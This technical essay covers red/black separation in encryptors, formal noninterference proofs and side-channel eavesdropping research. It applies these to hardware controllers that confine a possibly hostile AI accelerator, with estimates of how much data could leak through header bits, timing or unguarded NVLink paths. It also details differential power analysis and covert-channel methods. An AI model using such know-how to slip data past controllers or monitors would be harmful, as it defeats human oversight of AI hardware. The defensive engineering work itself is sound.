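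A voltage regulator protects the circuits it feeds from disturbances in the supply. It does much less to keep disturbances in those circuits from reaching the supply, which is what matters for secrecy. Suppose a red circuit draws 100 milliamps when it handles a 0 and 110 when it handles a 1. A *series regulator*, which sits between the supply and the circuit, keeps the circuit at a steady 5 volts but still draws the extra 10 milliamps from the supply. If the supply has a resistance of 0.1 ohms, its voltage is 1 millivolt lower when the circuit handles a 1 than when it handles a 0, and the black circuits on the same supply receive a faint copy of the plaintext.

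A *shunt regulator* avoids this by drawing a constant current and discarding whatever the circuit doesn't use. In this example it might always draw 120 milliamps, wasting 20 of them during a 0 and 10 during a 1, so the supply voltage stays constant. Gabrielson puts the efficiency of shunt regulators at about 20%, compared with up to 85% for ordinary switching supplies. Manufacturers had little reason to sell them, and he describes them as virtually unavailable commercially.

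Another method uses a transformer with separate windings for the two sides. The windings still act as the plates of a small capacitor, so fast red signals can pass between them. Designers put a grounded metal shield in the gap to carry those signals away, and this shield is the red/black boundary.

Filters deal with the remaining fast variations. A filter on the incoming mains has to let 60 cycles a second through, but one on a direct-current output can block almost everything that changes, so it can be smaller and still work at lower frequencies. Gabrielson places this output filter so that it crosses the barrier between red and black. If both its wires were in the same compartment, the signal could jump from one to the other without going through the filter.

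The grounds have to be separate too. In one design, Gabrielson splits the board's ground layer in two and joins the halves only at the connector. A single connection forms no loop, so red return current has no path through the black half. Each of the KIV-7's connectors similarly has its own signal ground pins and one pin for the metal chassis. Gabrielson also warns that a badly mounted filter can send return current through the chassis, which would undo the separation.

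### Cleaning the output

Ciphertext can carry traces of the plaintext to the black side. In the earlier example, the trace was an extra hundredth of a volt, but it could also be a difference in timing. If activity in the red circuits delays a pulse by 5 nanoseconds whenever the plaintext bit is 1, restoring each pulse to its proper voltage does not remove the delay.

Retiming removes the delay as well. A circuit called a latch reads each bit near the middle of its period and releases a new pulse at the next tick of a clean clock. At 64,000 bits a second, each bit lasts 15.6 microseconds, so the latch reads the same value even if the pulse is 5 nanoseconds late. The KG-84's oscillator ticks exactly 96 times per bit at that speed, which provides many possible times to read and send.

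The new pulse is only as clean as the clock and power supply that produce it. A latch whose supply carries a 1-millivolt copy of the plaintext will put roughly that millivolt back on its output. The KG-84 has the parts to avoid this, including black timing and black power boards, but public descriptions don't say exactly what its timing board does to the data. Gabrielson also suggests using a series regulator to even out the height of black output pulses. The regulator's poor reverse isolation doesn't matter there, because the leak enters on the protected side.

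The last boundary is the line itself. An optional adapter connects the KIV-7 through a transformer to up to 4 kilometres of field wire. The later WLA-7HS version encodes data so that the voltage keeps alternating, as a transformer requires. The transformer breaks the direct connection between the encryptor's ground and the line, but any trace of plaintext mixed into the signal still passes through. Fibre has the same limitation, since a laser driven by 1.01 volts can shine slightly brighter than one driven by 1.00. Any traces of plaintext therefore have to be removed before the signal reaches the transformer or the laser.

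Less is public about newer equipment. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-FLEX (KG-175F) Encryptor* gives the unit's speed as 1 gigabit a second in each direction and its typical power use as 32 watts. It lists the unit's emission standard as NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92 Level 1 but doesn't describe any internal partitions. For the KG-84, Crypto Museum lists a "theory textbook" among the official manuals but gives only its title. The KG-84's cipher, SAVILLE, is still secret, and early versions of the two boards that contain it were marked confidential.

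### Alarms and shutdown

The cipher can fail even when every partition works. If the key generator sticks and produces only zeros, then c = p ⊕ 0 = p, and the letter A is sent as the letter A. The sender may not notice. The receiving encryptor still has the correct key, so it prints nonsense, but by the time anyone there reports the problem, the message has already gone out in readable form.

A designer can guard against this by running two key generators from the same key and comparing every bit, or by watching for a stream that has stopped changing. When a check fails, a gate on the black side blocks the output. The gate should stay open only while it receives a continuous "all is well" signal, so that a dead alarm circuit also blocks the output. The KIV-7 has a separate alarm pin on each of its data connectors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff don't explain which faults trigger the alarms or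 how the unit stops its output.

The most detailed public account of this kind of engineering is *Security Concepts for Microprocessor Based Key Generator Controllers* (Bauer, Feiertag and colleagues, 1984), a study for a procurement office at Fort Meade, where NSA has its headquarters. It ranks the possible results of a fault from best to worst: the device keeps working without revealing secrets, shuts down, reveals secrets but alerts someone, or reveals them without alerting anyone.

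With older designs, engineers could work out what would happen if each component failed in turn. Bauer and colleagues considered this impossible for a microprocessor, because it has far too many components and its software can contain errors even when the hardware works. But microprocessors were cheaper, smaller and more capable, so the researchers looked for a way to use them safely.

### Dividing the controller into domains

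A key generator controller receives messages, sends the parts that need encrypting through the cipher and passes the results to the line. In the study's example, messages of up to 4,000 characters arrive at 19,200 bits a second. Each has a header that must stay readable and a body that must be encrypted.

Bauer and colleagues divided this work among four *domains*, each with its own program and memory. RED receives messages and BLACK sends them. ENCRYPT operates the key generator. PROCESS separates each message's header from its body and moves data between the other domains. The table lists the only communication allowed.

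| From | To RED | To ENCRYPT | To PROCESS | To BLACK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RED | – | No | Yes | No |
| ENCRYPT | No | – | Yes | No |
| PROCESS | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| BLACK | No | No | No | – |

The study rejected a simpler design, in which ENCRYPT sends its results directly to BLACK, because two programs would then be able to release data and engineers would have to check both. With PROCESS in sole control, all the rules about release apply to one program, and RED and BLACK need no security checking as long as the barriers between domains hold. The drawback is that PROCESS, which provides the bypass by handling the headers, has access to both readable text and the line, so one mistake in its code could send out an unencrypted message.

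The study also defined what it means for the barriers to hold. Domain B is isolated from domain A if deleting A's operations from any sequence of operations by the two never changes B's final state. The mechanism is correct if B is isolated from A for every pair with a "No" in the table and not isolated for every pair with a "Yes". The definition covers only the values that programs store and exchange, not a voltage that varies with the plaintext, so a controller could pass this test and still need all the shielding and filters described above.

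### Why the study preferred simple hardware

Bauer and colleagues first tried to build the four domains on one chip, Intel's 80286. Intel had designed it to keep programs apart, using tables that listed the memory each program could use. The group judged its protection better than that of any other widely used microprocessor but still inadequate for an encryptor.

One reason was that nobody could test or duplicate the protection circuits separately, because they were intertwined with the rest of the chip. Code at the highest privilege level could also bypass them with a barely documented instruction, and some necessary operations had to run at that level. The circuits couldn't control other chips that read memory directly, without going through the processor. After more than a year of study, the team still couldn't be sure that it had found all the problems.

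Their first alternative gave each domain its own processor. RED and BLACK each connect to PROCESS by a single serial line. If the designer fits drivers for only one direction, RED can only send and BLACK can only receive. ENCRYPT shares one block of memory with PROCESS and nothing else. A message then goes through these steps:

1. RED collects the whole message and sends it to PROCESS.
2. PROCESS finds where the body begins, copies only the body into the shared memory and sets a flag.
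3. ENCRYPT sees the flag, replaces the body with ciphertext and clears the flag.
4. PROCESS sends the readable header and the encrypted body to BLACK, which puts them on the line.

An inspector can check most of the separation by looking at the circuit board, because data can't cross where there is no wire, and a software update can't add one. But a three-domain version costs more, since it needs about twice as many chips as the 80286 design, and copying every message from one memory to another is too slow for links much faster than the example.

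The second alternative, called an *access map*, lets a processor use the shared wiring but checks every request. In its simplest form, it is a memory chip with one bit for each of 65,536 addresses. The processor's 16 address lines also go to this chip, which looks up whether the requested address is allowed. If it isn't, the map stops the system clock, which halts everything. When one processor serves several domains in turn, another circuit selects the right map and clears the processor's internal memory at each change, so no data is left for the next domain.

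An access map can supervise any processor or group of processors, and engineers can test the map without understanding what is inside them. That makes it closer to an AI chip controller than anything else in the study. An accelerator is far more complicated than an 80286 and routinely reads and writes memory directly. An inspector who will never fully understand such a chip could still check a simple device on its connections. However, the map checks only addresses, not whether the data going to a permitted address is harmless.

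Because the map is separate, designers can also install two and compare them. The study proposed calculating the risk with a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each change depends only on the system's current state. The study's example has six parts that can fail, so there are 64 combinations of working and broken parts. The system can also be either running or shut down, which makes 128 states. Grouping equivalent states reduces these to six, one of which is "insecure".

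As a simplified example, suppose each map fails independently, once in 100,000 hours on average, and that a failed map allows every access. A single map then has about an 8% chance of failing within a year. With two maps that nobody tests, the chance that both fail within a year is about 0.7%. Now suppose the system deliberately attempts a forbidden access once a day and shuts down if either map allows it. Protection is then lost only if both maps fail between one test and the next, which has about a 1 in 48,000 chance of happening in a year. This assumes that the test and the shutdown circuit always work, and that the maps don't share a design error. The study recommended building the two maps differently to make a shared error less likely.

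### Both sides on one chip

Separate processors and boards take up space, so designers eventually wanted red and black circuits on one chip. Much of the public work on this uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which contain a grid of small logic blocks and short wires that the customer connects by loading a configuration file. By default, the design tools place blocks wherever the wiring is shortest, so parts of a red circuit can end up in the middle of a black one.

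*Moats and Drawbridges* (Huffmire et al., 2007) proposed a way to keep circuits on the same chip apart. A *moat* is a strip of unused blocks around a circuit. If the strip is wider than the longest wire the tools are allowed to use, no wire can reach across it. A *drawbridge* is a permitted connection with a fixed route, which a checking program traces through the finished configuration. The method also covers connections that several circuits share, and erases what a circuit leaves behind when another takes over its part of the chip. The access map's designers had to clear their processor between domains for the same reason.

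The chipmaker Xilinx, now part of AMD, turned similar ideas into a commercial method called the Isolation Design Flow. The designer gives each function its own region and leaves a *fence* of unused blocks between regions. Signals may cross only on approved routes. A separate program then checks the layout, the wiring and the placement of the external pins, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the tools that produced it. These checks serve the same purpose as looking over the study's circuit board, but the inspector now has to trust a program to check the wiring.

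Moats and fences separate the logic and routing of the red and black regions, but the regions still share a silicon substrate, which conducts small noise currents between them. They also normally share a core power supply and often a clock. If a busy red region draws one extra amp through a shared resistance of a thousandth of an ohm, the voltage falls by 1 millivolt and logic in the black region runs slightly slower. A circuit there can detect the change by measuring how fast a loop of gates switches, even though no wire crosses the fence. Researchers have recovered secrets this way in laboratory experiments. To separate the power as well, as the KG-84 did, a designer has to put red and black on separate chips with their own supplies and an isolator between them.

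## Formal models: proving that the cipher is the only path

Putting red and black on separate chips also lets an inspector list every connection between them. Rushby (1981) built a theory on this in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*. He argued that designers should first imagine each part of a secure system in its own box, joined to the others only by known wires, and work out what each box must do. If all the parts later have to share one processor, the software's only security task is to make the shared machine behave exactly like the separate boxes.

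### The encryptor as four boxes

The usual approach at the time was a *security kernel*, a small core program that enforced one rule across a whole computer. Rushby's example of how this went wrong was the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up passed freely, but a human officer had to approve each message going down. The designers built the Guard on a kernel that allowed only upward flow, so the downward half needed *trusted processes*, programs with permission to break the kernel's rule. Verifying them took far more effort than planned.

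An encryptor has the same difficulty because red data must reach the black side, but only by certain routes. Rushby described an encryptor that sits between a host computer and a packet network. The red component takes packets from the host and sends their contents through the cipher to the black component, which puts them on the network. The network's switches must read each packet's header, so headers go around the cipher on a bypass.

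The red component also handles network protocols and storage, and Rushby considered its software too large and complex to verify. A bug or hidden instruction could make it send the user's data over the bypass. He therefore placed a small program, called a *censor*, on the bypass to check whether everything passing through looks like a legitimate header.

```
Host --> Red --> Cipher --> Black --> Network
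          |                   ^
          +-----> Censor -----+
```

Each name is a box and each arrow is a one-way wire. The drawing shows only outgoing traffic. Deleting the arrows from Red to Cipher and from Red to Censor leaves no path from Red to Black, so the cipher and the censor are the only routes. If the two sides also shared a memory chip that Red could write to and Black could read, the path Red → Memory → Black would remain.

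In this design the censor is the only software that needs verifying, since Rushby treats the cipher as a trusted physical device. More software needed verifying in Bauer and colleagues' four-domain controller, where the PROCESS program handled whole readable messages.

How much a censor lets through depends on how much choice a valid header allows. Suppose the censor fixes every bit of a 160-bit header except an 8-bit destination and a 6-bit priority code. Red can then choose among 2¹⁴ headers, so it can hide up to 14 bits in each packet. At 1,000 packets a second, red would need 18 years to leak a terabyte, but only 19 packets to leak a 256-bit key. Rushby thought a fairly simple censor could reduce the leak to an acceptable level. That seems reasonable for bulk data, but the keys would have to stay inside the cipher box, where red can't read them.

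### Noninterference

It is easy to see on paper that no path remains, but proving it for a working computer requires a precise test, like the one Bauer and colleagues set for isolated domains. Most later work builds on the version in *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982). Under this version, called *noninterference*, deleting everything one group of users does must not change what another group sees.

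Let w be any sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it. Let black(w) be what the black side observes after w, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with all of red's commands deleted. Red does not interfere with black if

black(w) = black(purge(w)) for every possible w.

A proof about every input sequence is much stronger than a test because it covers sequences no operator would type, including those that would set off a hidden instruction.

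Encryption fails this definition even when it works perfectly. In the teleprinter example, the operator typed A, the key character was 01101, and the black side received 10101. If we delete the keystroke, the black side receives nothing, so red has interfered. Keeping the line busy by encrypting 00000 whenever the operator is idle doesn't help, because the black side then receives 01101 instead of 10101. An interceptor who doesn't know the key learns nothing from either character, but under the definition, any change in the output counts as interference.

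Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, pointed out that the available rules could only forbid red to interfere with black or allow it, and that neither was suitable. All of black's traffic originates with red, so forbidding interference is too strict, but allowing it would let plaintext pass directly to black.

### Cutting the channels in software

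In 1981, Rushby proposed removing the permitted routes first and then requiring strict isolation of whatever remained. If the routes were physical wires, an engineer could simply cut them. Two programs on one processor communicate through something they share, such as a memory location X that one writes and the other reads. Rushby removed this channel in the model by giving each program its own copy, X1 for the writer and X2 for the reader. If a proof then shows that the two programs are isolated, X was the only channel between them.

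To prove the isolation, he proposed a method called *proof of separability*, which compares the shared machine with an imaginary private machine for each program. Let X now be the state of the whole machine before an instruction, and Y its state afterwards. The function REDABS extracts the part of a state that belongs to red's private machine, and BLACKABS does the same for black. When the processor runs an instruction for red, REDABS(Y) must equal the state that red's private machine would have produced, and BLACKABS(Y) must equal BLACKABS(X), so that black's part of the state is unchanged. Four more conditions cover input and output devices, which can alter memory or interrupt the processor. For example, a black device must not change red's part of the state.

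These conditions compare the values of variables. An older method, information flow analysis, labelled each variable with a colour and rejected any operation that mixed colours. When the processor switches from red to black, the kernel has to save red's registers and load black's, so a single operation handles both colours. Proof of separability can accept this harmless swap, which information flow analysis would reject.

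The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, built a kernel of this kind for uses such as the encryptor. It ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and used only about 5,000 words of memory. Each program had a fixed block of memory and its own devices. The designers banned direct memory access, in which a device reads or writes memory without using the processor, because it bypassed the PDP-11's memory protection.

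By 1992 Rushby accepted that cutting the permitted channels was a "subtly flawed" way to find hidden ones, and credited Jeremy Jacob with showing this in 1989. The method can fail, for example, if black is meant to set a "ready" flag for red to read, but nothing stops red from setting the flag and black from reading it. Cutting the permitted channel by giving each side its own copy of the flag also removes the channel from red to black. The proof of isolation then succeeds, even though red can still signal to black on the real machine. The method for proving complete isolation needed only minor corrections.

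Rushby's replacement for the original purge, *ipurge*, deletes a red action only if no permitted intermediary acts after it, a rule Thomas Haigh and William Young had proposed. In the sequence r₁, c, r₂, red sends a packet, the cipher runs, and red sends a second packet. The original purge deletes both r₁ and r₂, while *ipurge* keeps r₁, because the cipher ran after it, and deletes r₂. The system is secure if black(w) = black(ipurge(w)) for every sequence w. Black may then see effects of the first packet but none of the second until the cipher or the bypass has run again.

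Nobody can check every sequence one by one, so Rushby proved that three conditions on single steps are enough:

- What a component outputs depends only on its own view of the machine.
- A step by one component leaves unchanged the view of any component it isn't allowed to affect directly.
- When a step does change a component's view, the change depends only on what that component and the one taking the step could already see.

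Rushby had a computer program check the proof, with good reason. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of indirect flows had been wrong, his own cutting method had failed, and he believed Haigh and Young's version of the theorem was wrong too. All of them were specialists working on models far simpler than a real encryptor.

The new definition still covers only the route data takes. A faulty cipher that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it, because the cipher would still have run after each of red's packets. Rushby noted that specifying what the cipher and the bypass must do is a separate problem.

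### Two systems with proofs

Goguen and Meseguer divided the work of verifying a system's security into four steps: find out what security the users need, state those needs formally, model the system, and prove that the model meets them. Only the last step is purely mathematical. With a real machine, much of the effort goes into showing that the model matches the machine.

The AAMP7G is a processor for embedded systems made by Rockwell Collins, a US avionics company. It runs several programs in separate partitions, and its microcode, the built-in code that carries out each instruction, keeps them apart. Greve, Richards and Wilding (2004) describe their proof of this separation in *A Summary of Intrinsic Partitioning Verification*.

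Their theorem divides memory into segments. A policy lists which segments may directly influence each one. Take a segment s and two possible states of the processor that agree on three things:

- which partition is running
- the contents of s
- the contents of every segment that belongs to the running partition and may influence s

After one step, s must have the same contents in both cases. Suppose s is black's buffer, red is running, and the policy gives red no direct influence over s. The third item is then empty, so nothing in red's memory can affect black's buffer.

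No existing standard contained this theorem, so the engineers had to argue that it was the right one. They proved that a simple firewall worked, assuming only this theorem about the microcode that separates the partitions. That suggests the theorem captures what designers need, although a firewall is only one application.

The model was about 3,000 lines long. It treated memory the way the microcode's programmers did, as one long row of addresses with only two operations, read and write. This made the proof much harder but made the model easier to compare with the microcode. NSA evaluators made that comparison in March 2004. They could rerun the proof on a computer in about four hours, so they spent most of their time checking that the model described the actual processor. Wilding (2006) reports in *Using Formal Methods in a Security Certification* that the model and the microcode corresponded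 line for line. The AAMP7G was certified in May 2005 to process information at all classification levels at once.

The theorem assumes that the processor starts in a secure state, with its internal tables well formed and not overlapping. It also leaves the choice of policy to the designer. If someone loads a policy that lets red write to black's buffer, the microcode allows it. Since the model describes microcode, the proof also assumes that the circuits execute it correctly. Rockwell Collins' *Turnstile* (2007), a presentation on a product that uses the chip, describes the proof as covering a single processor with several partitions.

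The other well-known proof concerns seL4, a small general-purpose operating system kernel. The paper *seL4* presents a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C control the flow of information between partitions. The property is a variant of the one Rushby defined in 1992, with isolated partitions and controlled channels between them. The proof applies only when the kernel is configured in a particular way, and the developers had to modify the kernel before the proof would hold.

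The specification also left some choices open. If it lets the kernel run either of two waiting programs, a kernel that picks the first whenever a secret bit is 0 and the second whenever it is 1 obeys the specification but leaks the bit. The specification therefore has to settle every choice that anyone could observe. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the work, made the original specification extensible because writing a second version of the specification by hand would have duplicated about 98% of it, according to the group's page *Verified information flow security*.

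The *seL4* proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are all correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, also describes a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C, which addresses the assumption about the compiler. The hardware assumption matters most for red/black separation, because it reduces everything the chip does to values in registers and memory.

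### What a model leaves out

Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users could probably get information in ways outside the system, and said they would not try to describe those ways. Under their definition, the only outputs visible on the black side are those the modeller has written down.

A model that records the teleprinter's output as bits therefore leaves out the extra hundredth of a volt. A modeller could record the voltage instead, and the attempted proof would then fail, as it should. But the modeller would need to know about the leak beforehand and have a formula for it. The test would also have to allow for small differences, because two measured voltages are never exactly equal, and how small a difference is harmless depends on the interceptor's equipment. These proofs therefore cover power, heat and radio leaks only if someone models them, and finding them is laboratory work.

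Time is easier to include, because a digital machine counts it in clock ticks. Suppose a cipher takes 100 ticks to encrypt one packet and 103 to encrypt another. If the observations on the black side include the tick at which each packet arrives, the two cases differ and the model shows the leak. Releasing every packet at the next multiple of 128 ticks removes the difference, much as retiming cleaned up the encryptor's pulses.

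On a shared processor, timing is harder to control. Red's work fills the *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and black then runs slower or faster depending on what red left there. Trustworthy Systems excluded timing channels from its information flow work and handed them to a separate project. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of conference slides, proposes *time protection* as a systematic way to prevent them. The kernel divides some shared hardware between programs, clears the rest whenever it switches programs, and makes every switch take the same time. Proving that this works would require a complete list of the places in the chip where one program can leave a trace that affects another's speed.

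### The same graph for an accelerator

With an accelerator in place of the red component, the simplest graph is

```
Accelerator <--> Controller <--> Network
```

If we delete the controller, no path remains. A real accelerator has more connections than this. Suppose its NVLink cables run directly to a neighbouring accelerator whose network connection has no controller. The path Accelerator → Neighbour → Network then remains after the deletion, even though the first accelerator's own network connection is fully guarded. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* makes a similar point about network taps, which must intercept all or almost all communication with the accelerators to be effective. The "almost" is there because an inspector also wants to know how much data a path can carry, while the graph shows only whether the path exists.

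Like the access map, Rushby's approach requires no model of the accelerator. It requires proofs only about the parts around the red component, so the argument keeps the same form even if the accelerator's owner is hostile.

The proof about the controller would start with the controller's internal graph. Data from the accelerator's side may reach the network's side only through the cipher or a censor, with no shared memory or flag between the two sides. The controller also needs memory that the accelerator cannot address. The British kernel avoided that problem by banning direct memory access, but accelerators depend on it.

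Next, someone would have to prove what the cipher and the censor do, and the accelerator's speed makes it much harder for the censor to limit leaks. Suppose a network card sends 50 gigabytes a second in packets of 4,096 bytes, and the censor again leaves 14 bits of choice in each header. That is about 12 million packets a second, which can carry 21 megabytes of hidden data a second, enough to leak a terabyte in 13 hours instead of 18 years. A censor that was adequate for a 1980s packet network would be nearly useless here. Having the controller write the headers itself, from a fixed list of permitted connections, would be safer.

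The controller also needs a proof of integrity, which the encryptor's graph doesn't provide. Nothing the accelerator sends may alter the rules, the software that checks them or the signing key. The original strict form of noninterference is right for this, since it requires that deleting all of the accelerator's messages leave these three unchanged. The count of completed work must change with the accelerator's activity, so it belongs in a separate part of memory. Updates from outside may change the rules, but only through a signature check, which is another permitted route of the kind ipurge was designed to handle.

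These proofs would assume, like those for the AAMP7G and seL4, that the controller starts in a secure state and that its circuits work as designed. The model would have to include the timing of outgoing packets, because a hostile accelerator can vary it on purpose. A proof about the controller alone can't show that every connection to the accelerator passes through the controller. Someone has to establish that by examining the physical chip, its package and its cables.

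## Laboratory experiments: leakage through radio, light and shared power

The proofs for the AAMP7G and seL4 treat a chip as a set of stored values. Real equipment also emits physical signals, and civilian researchers began to publish measurements of these emissions in the 1980s. The researchers couldn't see the military emission limits, so most of them tried to read data from ordinary commercial equipment at a distance.

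### Displays and cables

Wim van Eck, of the Dutch post and telephone company's research laboratory, studied cathode-ray displays in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (van Eck, 1985). These displays draw the picture line by line, as televisions of the time did. They amplify the video signal to several hundred volts before drawing it, so the picture dominates what they radiate. Using an ordinary television set, a simple antenna and about $15 of extra circuitry to hold the image steady, van Eck saw a clear copy of the screen from about 50 metres away. For displays in metal cases, the distance was about 10 metres.

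All the displays he tested met the radio interference limits proposed at the time. Those limits are meant to protect other people's radio reception, and an eavesdropper can sometimes read a signal that is too weak to disturb it.

Van Eck also estimated maximum ranges of 1 kilometre for displays in plastic cases and 200 metres for those in metal ones. Under the far-field rule, the signal weakens by 26 dB between 50 metres and 1 kilometre. He expected a directional antenna to make up at least 10 dB of that loss and reflections up to 3 dB. The other 13 dB or so would have to come from receiving frequencies between the television channels, where the displays radiated most strongly but his set couldn't tune.

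The metal cases shielded poorly. They cut the range from 50 metres to 10, which corresponds to only 14 dB of attenuation, while the Department of Defense expected about 60 dB from a shield added to an existing room. A display's case needs openings for the screen, the cables and usually the cooling air.

Van Eck's results also count against masking, the method behind NSA's rule about running ten teleprinters at once. He found that a roomful of displays gave little protection, because even two units of the same model resonated at different frequencies. An eavesdropper could tune to one and ignore the rest.

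In *Compromising Emanations* (2003), Kuhn tested later displays, which used faster signals, in an unshielded office with professional receivers. A screen redraws its picture 60 to 85 times a second, and the text usually stays the same over many redraws, so he averaged successive frames. The noise differs from frame to frame, so averaging n frames reduces it by a factor of √n and leaves the text at full strength.

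A very simple matching program recovered a paragraph of text from 256 averaged frames, or three to four seconds of signal, with only one letter wrong (0.13% of the characters). With 16 frames, it got 34% of the characters wrong, although the noise was only 4 times (12 dB) higher.

The worse copy would still have been useful to an eavesdropper who wanted a password or key and could test his guesses. Kuhn calculated that it left about 1.8 bits of uncertainty per character. A random ten-character password made from the 95 printable characters starts with about 66 bits of uncertainty. The copy reduces that to about 18 bits, which leaves a few hundred thousand likely candidates for a computer to try.

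A laptop gave a clearer signal than many cathode-ray displays. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (Kuhn, 2006) shows readable text recovered from a laptop 10 metres away, through three plasterboard walls, in a building with more than a hundred other computers. Kuhn used no directional antenna and averaged only 12 frames. The signal came from the digital cable that carries the picture through the hinge to the screen.

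Data on a communications line normally passes only once, so an eavesdropper can't average repeated copies, but the data can still leak. In *The Threat of Information Theft by Reception of Radiation from RS-232 Cables*, Smulders (1990) used a standard radio receiver to pick up and decode serial data from several metres away, even when the cable was shielded. He also estimated how the error rate would rise with distance.

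RS-232 sends data slowly, but its voltage switches levels in a fraction of a microsecond. Each switch makes the cable ring briefly at radio frequencies, because the cable and the equipment at its ends form a resonant circuit through the ground. Shielding the wires doesn't necessarily break that circuit. The 1987 handbook required extra protection for these same 15-volt signals, and Smulders's results suggest that the protection was needed.

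### Indicator lights and a bank's encryptor

Modems of the period had a light-emitting diode (LED) that flickered as data passed. Designers often connected it to the data line through an ordinary logic gate, and an LED can switch in tens of nanoseconds, so the light followed the data bit by bit. It was usually lit for a 0 and dark for a 1.

Loughry and Umphress (2002), in *Information Leakage from Optical Emanations*, tested 164 lights on 39 devices by putting a sensor directly against each light. They sorted the lights into three classes: Class I lights showed only the state of the device, such as whether it was on, Class II lights showed how busy it was, and Class III lights reproduced the data it was handling. Fourteen of the devices had at least one Class III light. Nearly all were modems or similar communications equipment, along with two internet routers. None of the disk drives or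 local network cards tested had one.

The researchers then tested four modems indoors at distances of 5 to 38 metres, using a 10-centimetre lens. They could read data from at least 20 metres away, but they didn't measure error rates during the distance tests. They recovered data without errors at speeds up to 56,000 bits a second. They estimated that the method would work at up to about 10 million bits a second and several hundred metres, but tested neither.

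Their paper's abstract also says an attacker can get plaintext from encryption systems. The evidence for this is a diagram in the installation manual for the Paradyne InfoLock 2811-11, a link encryptor that banks used for wire transfers and cash machines. The diagram shows the lights for transmitted and received data on the red side, so Loughry and Umphress concluded that the lights would show everything in plaintext. None of the 39 devices they measured was an encryptor, so they never recovered plaintext from one.

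Their conclusion is plausible, since modems with similar lights did leak. But a light on a red wire doesn't always reproduce the data. One of the fax modems they tested also had data lights, but each flash lasted at least 20 milliseconds, far too long to show individual bits. Settling the question would have required putting a sensor on an InfoLock.

That fax modem also shows how to fix the problem, which is to make each flash last at least as long as a whole character. At 9,600 bits a second, that is about a millisecond, including the start and stop bits. The light then shows only that a character has passed. This stops accidental leaks, but Loughry and Umphress warn that a patient attacker could still vary the timing of the characters. For example, hostile software could send a character in a slot to signal a 1 and leave a slot empty to signal a 0. With 960 slots a second, it could send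 a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

They considered Class I lights low risk because they thought a power light could reveal at most one bit. But the experiments in *Optical Cryptanalysis* recovered secret keys from the power lights of several consumer devices by measuring tiny changes in brightness during encryption. The lights weren't connected to any data, but they shared a power supply with the circuits that handled it.

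### Keys in the power supply

Smartcard makers discovered the same weakness in the 1990s. A smartcard is a single chip that gets its power from the terminal. According to the *Emission Security* chapter of Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2001), each line of the chip's internal data bus that changes state can alter the supply current by several hundred microamps. A resistor in the ground wire and an oscilloscope are enough to see these changes.

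In 1998, the cryptographer Paul Kocher developed *differential power analysis*, a way to find a key in power recordings too noisy to read directly. It works on ciphers such as DES because they use the key in small pieces. In the last round of DES, eight lookup tables each combine 6 bits of data with 6 bits of the key.

The analyst records the current during several hundred encryptions, then guesses the 6 key bits for one table. From each guess, the analyst calculates what the table would have produced in every encryption, sorts the recordings into two groups by that result, and averages each group. If the guess is right, the two averages differ at the moment the chip handled that value, but if it is wrong, the averages are nearly the same because the sorting is effectively random.

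There are 64 possible guesses per table, so all eight tables take 512. This gives 48 of the 56 key bits, and the analyst can find the last 8 by trying all 256 combinations. Without the recordings, the analyst would have to search up to 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 72 million billion.

As with Kuhn's screens, averaging repeated recordings reduces the noise. With 400 recordings, the noise falls by a factor of 20, so a difference much smaller than the noise in any one recording becomes visible. A key is easier to recover than the messages it protects because it stays the same across recordings, while the plaintext may change each time.

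According to Anderson, a smartcard is hard to defend because it has almost no room for filters and may draw its power from a terminal that belongs to the attacker. A guarantee processor would have more room for filters but the same power supply problem, since the accelerator's owner would provide the electricity.

An attacker can use an antenna instead of the resistor. Kuhn mentions an academic demonstration in which an antenna 5 metres away picked up secret values from an encryption module inside a server.

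### Sharing a chip or a power supply

In *Screaming Channels* (2018), Camurati and colleagues studied chips that have a processor and a radio on the same piece of silicon. Electrical noise from the processor reached the radio, which amplified it and broadcast it along with its normal signal. The researchers recovered a full 128-bit key from a common Bluetooth chip at 10 metres. They worked in an anechoic chamber, which blocks outside signals and absorbs reflections, so the range in an ordinary office could be shorter. The processor and radio on this chip were at most a few millimetres apart, whereas NSTISSC told most sites to keep red processors at least 3 metres from any transmitter.

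In *FPGA-Based Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks* (2018), Zhao and Suh built a voltage sensor from loops of logic gates and used it to recover a key from a separate encryption circuit on the same FPGA. They could also use the sensor to observe an ordinary processor that shared the chip. A fence between the two circuits would still have left them sharing a power supply.

Separate circuit boards can still leak information to each other if they share a power supply. In *C3APSULe*, Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer (2020) passed messages between boards whose only useful connection was a shared power supply unit. The receiver was an FPGA, and the sender could be another FPGA, a CPU or a GPU. Every sender was programmed to transmit to the receiver, so the experiment demonstrates a covert channel out of a GPU but is weaker evidence that a GPU would leak a key this way unintentionally.

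Two teams published attacks on small AI chips in 2025. In *BarraCUDA*, Horváth and colleagues held a probe near an Nvidia Jetson, a module for robots and cameras, and recovered some of the weights of the neural network it was running. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian and colleagues took similar measurements of Google's Edge TPU and worked out the type and size of each layer in a network with 99.91% accuracy, but did not recover the weights. Weights stay the same from one run to the next, so, as with keys, an attacker can average measurements from many runs to reduce noise.

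Both chips use around 10 watts or less. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, or some 700 amps at roughly 1 volt. The current from one bus line on a smartcard, roughly 300 microamps, is about 2 million times smaller, a difference of 127 dB. That ratio overstates the protection, because a steady current isn't noise and an analyst can place a probe over one part of the chip. Still, any single accidental signal is probably harder to pick out on a large accelerator doing thousands of things at once than on a smartcard.

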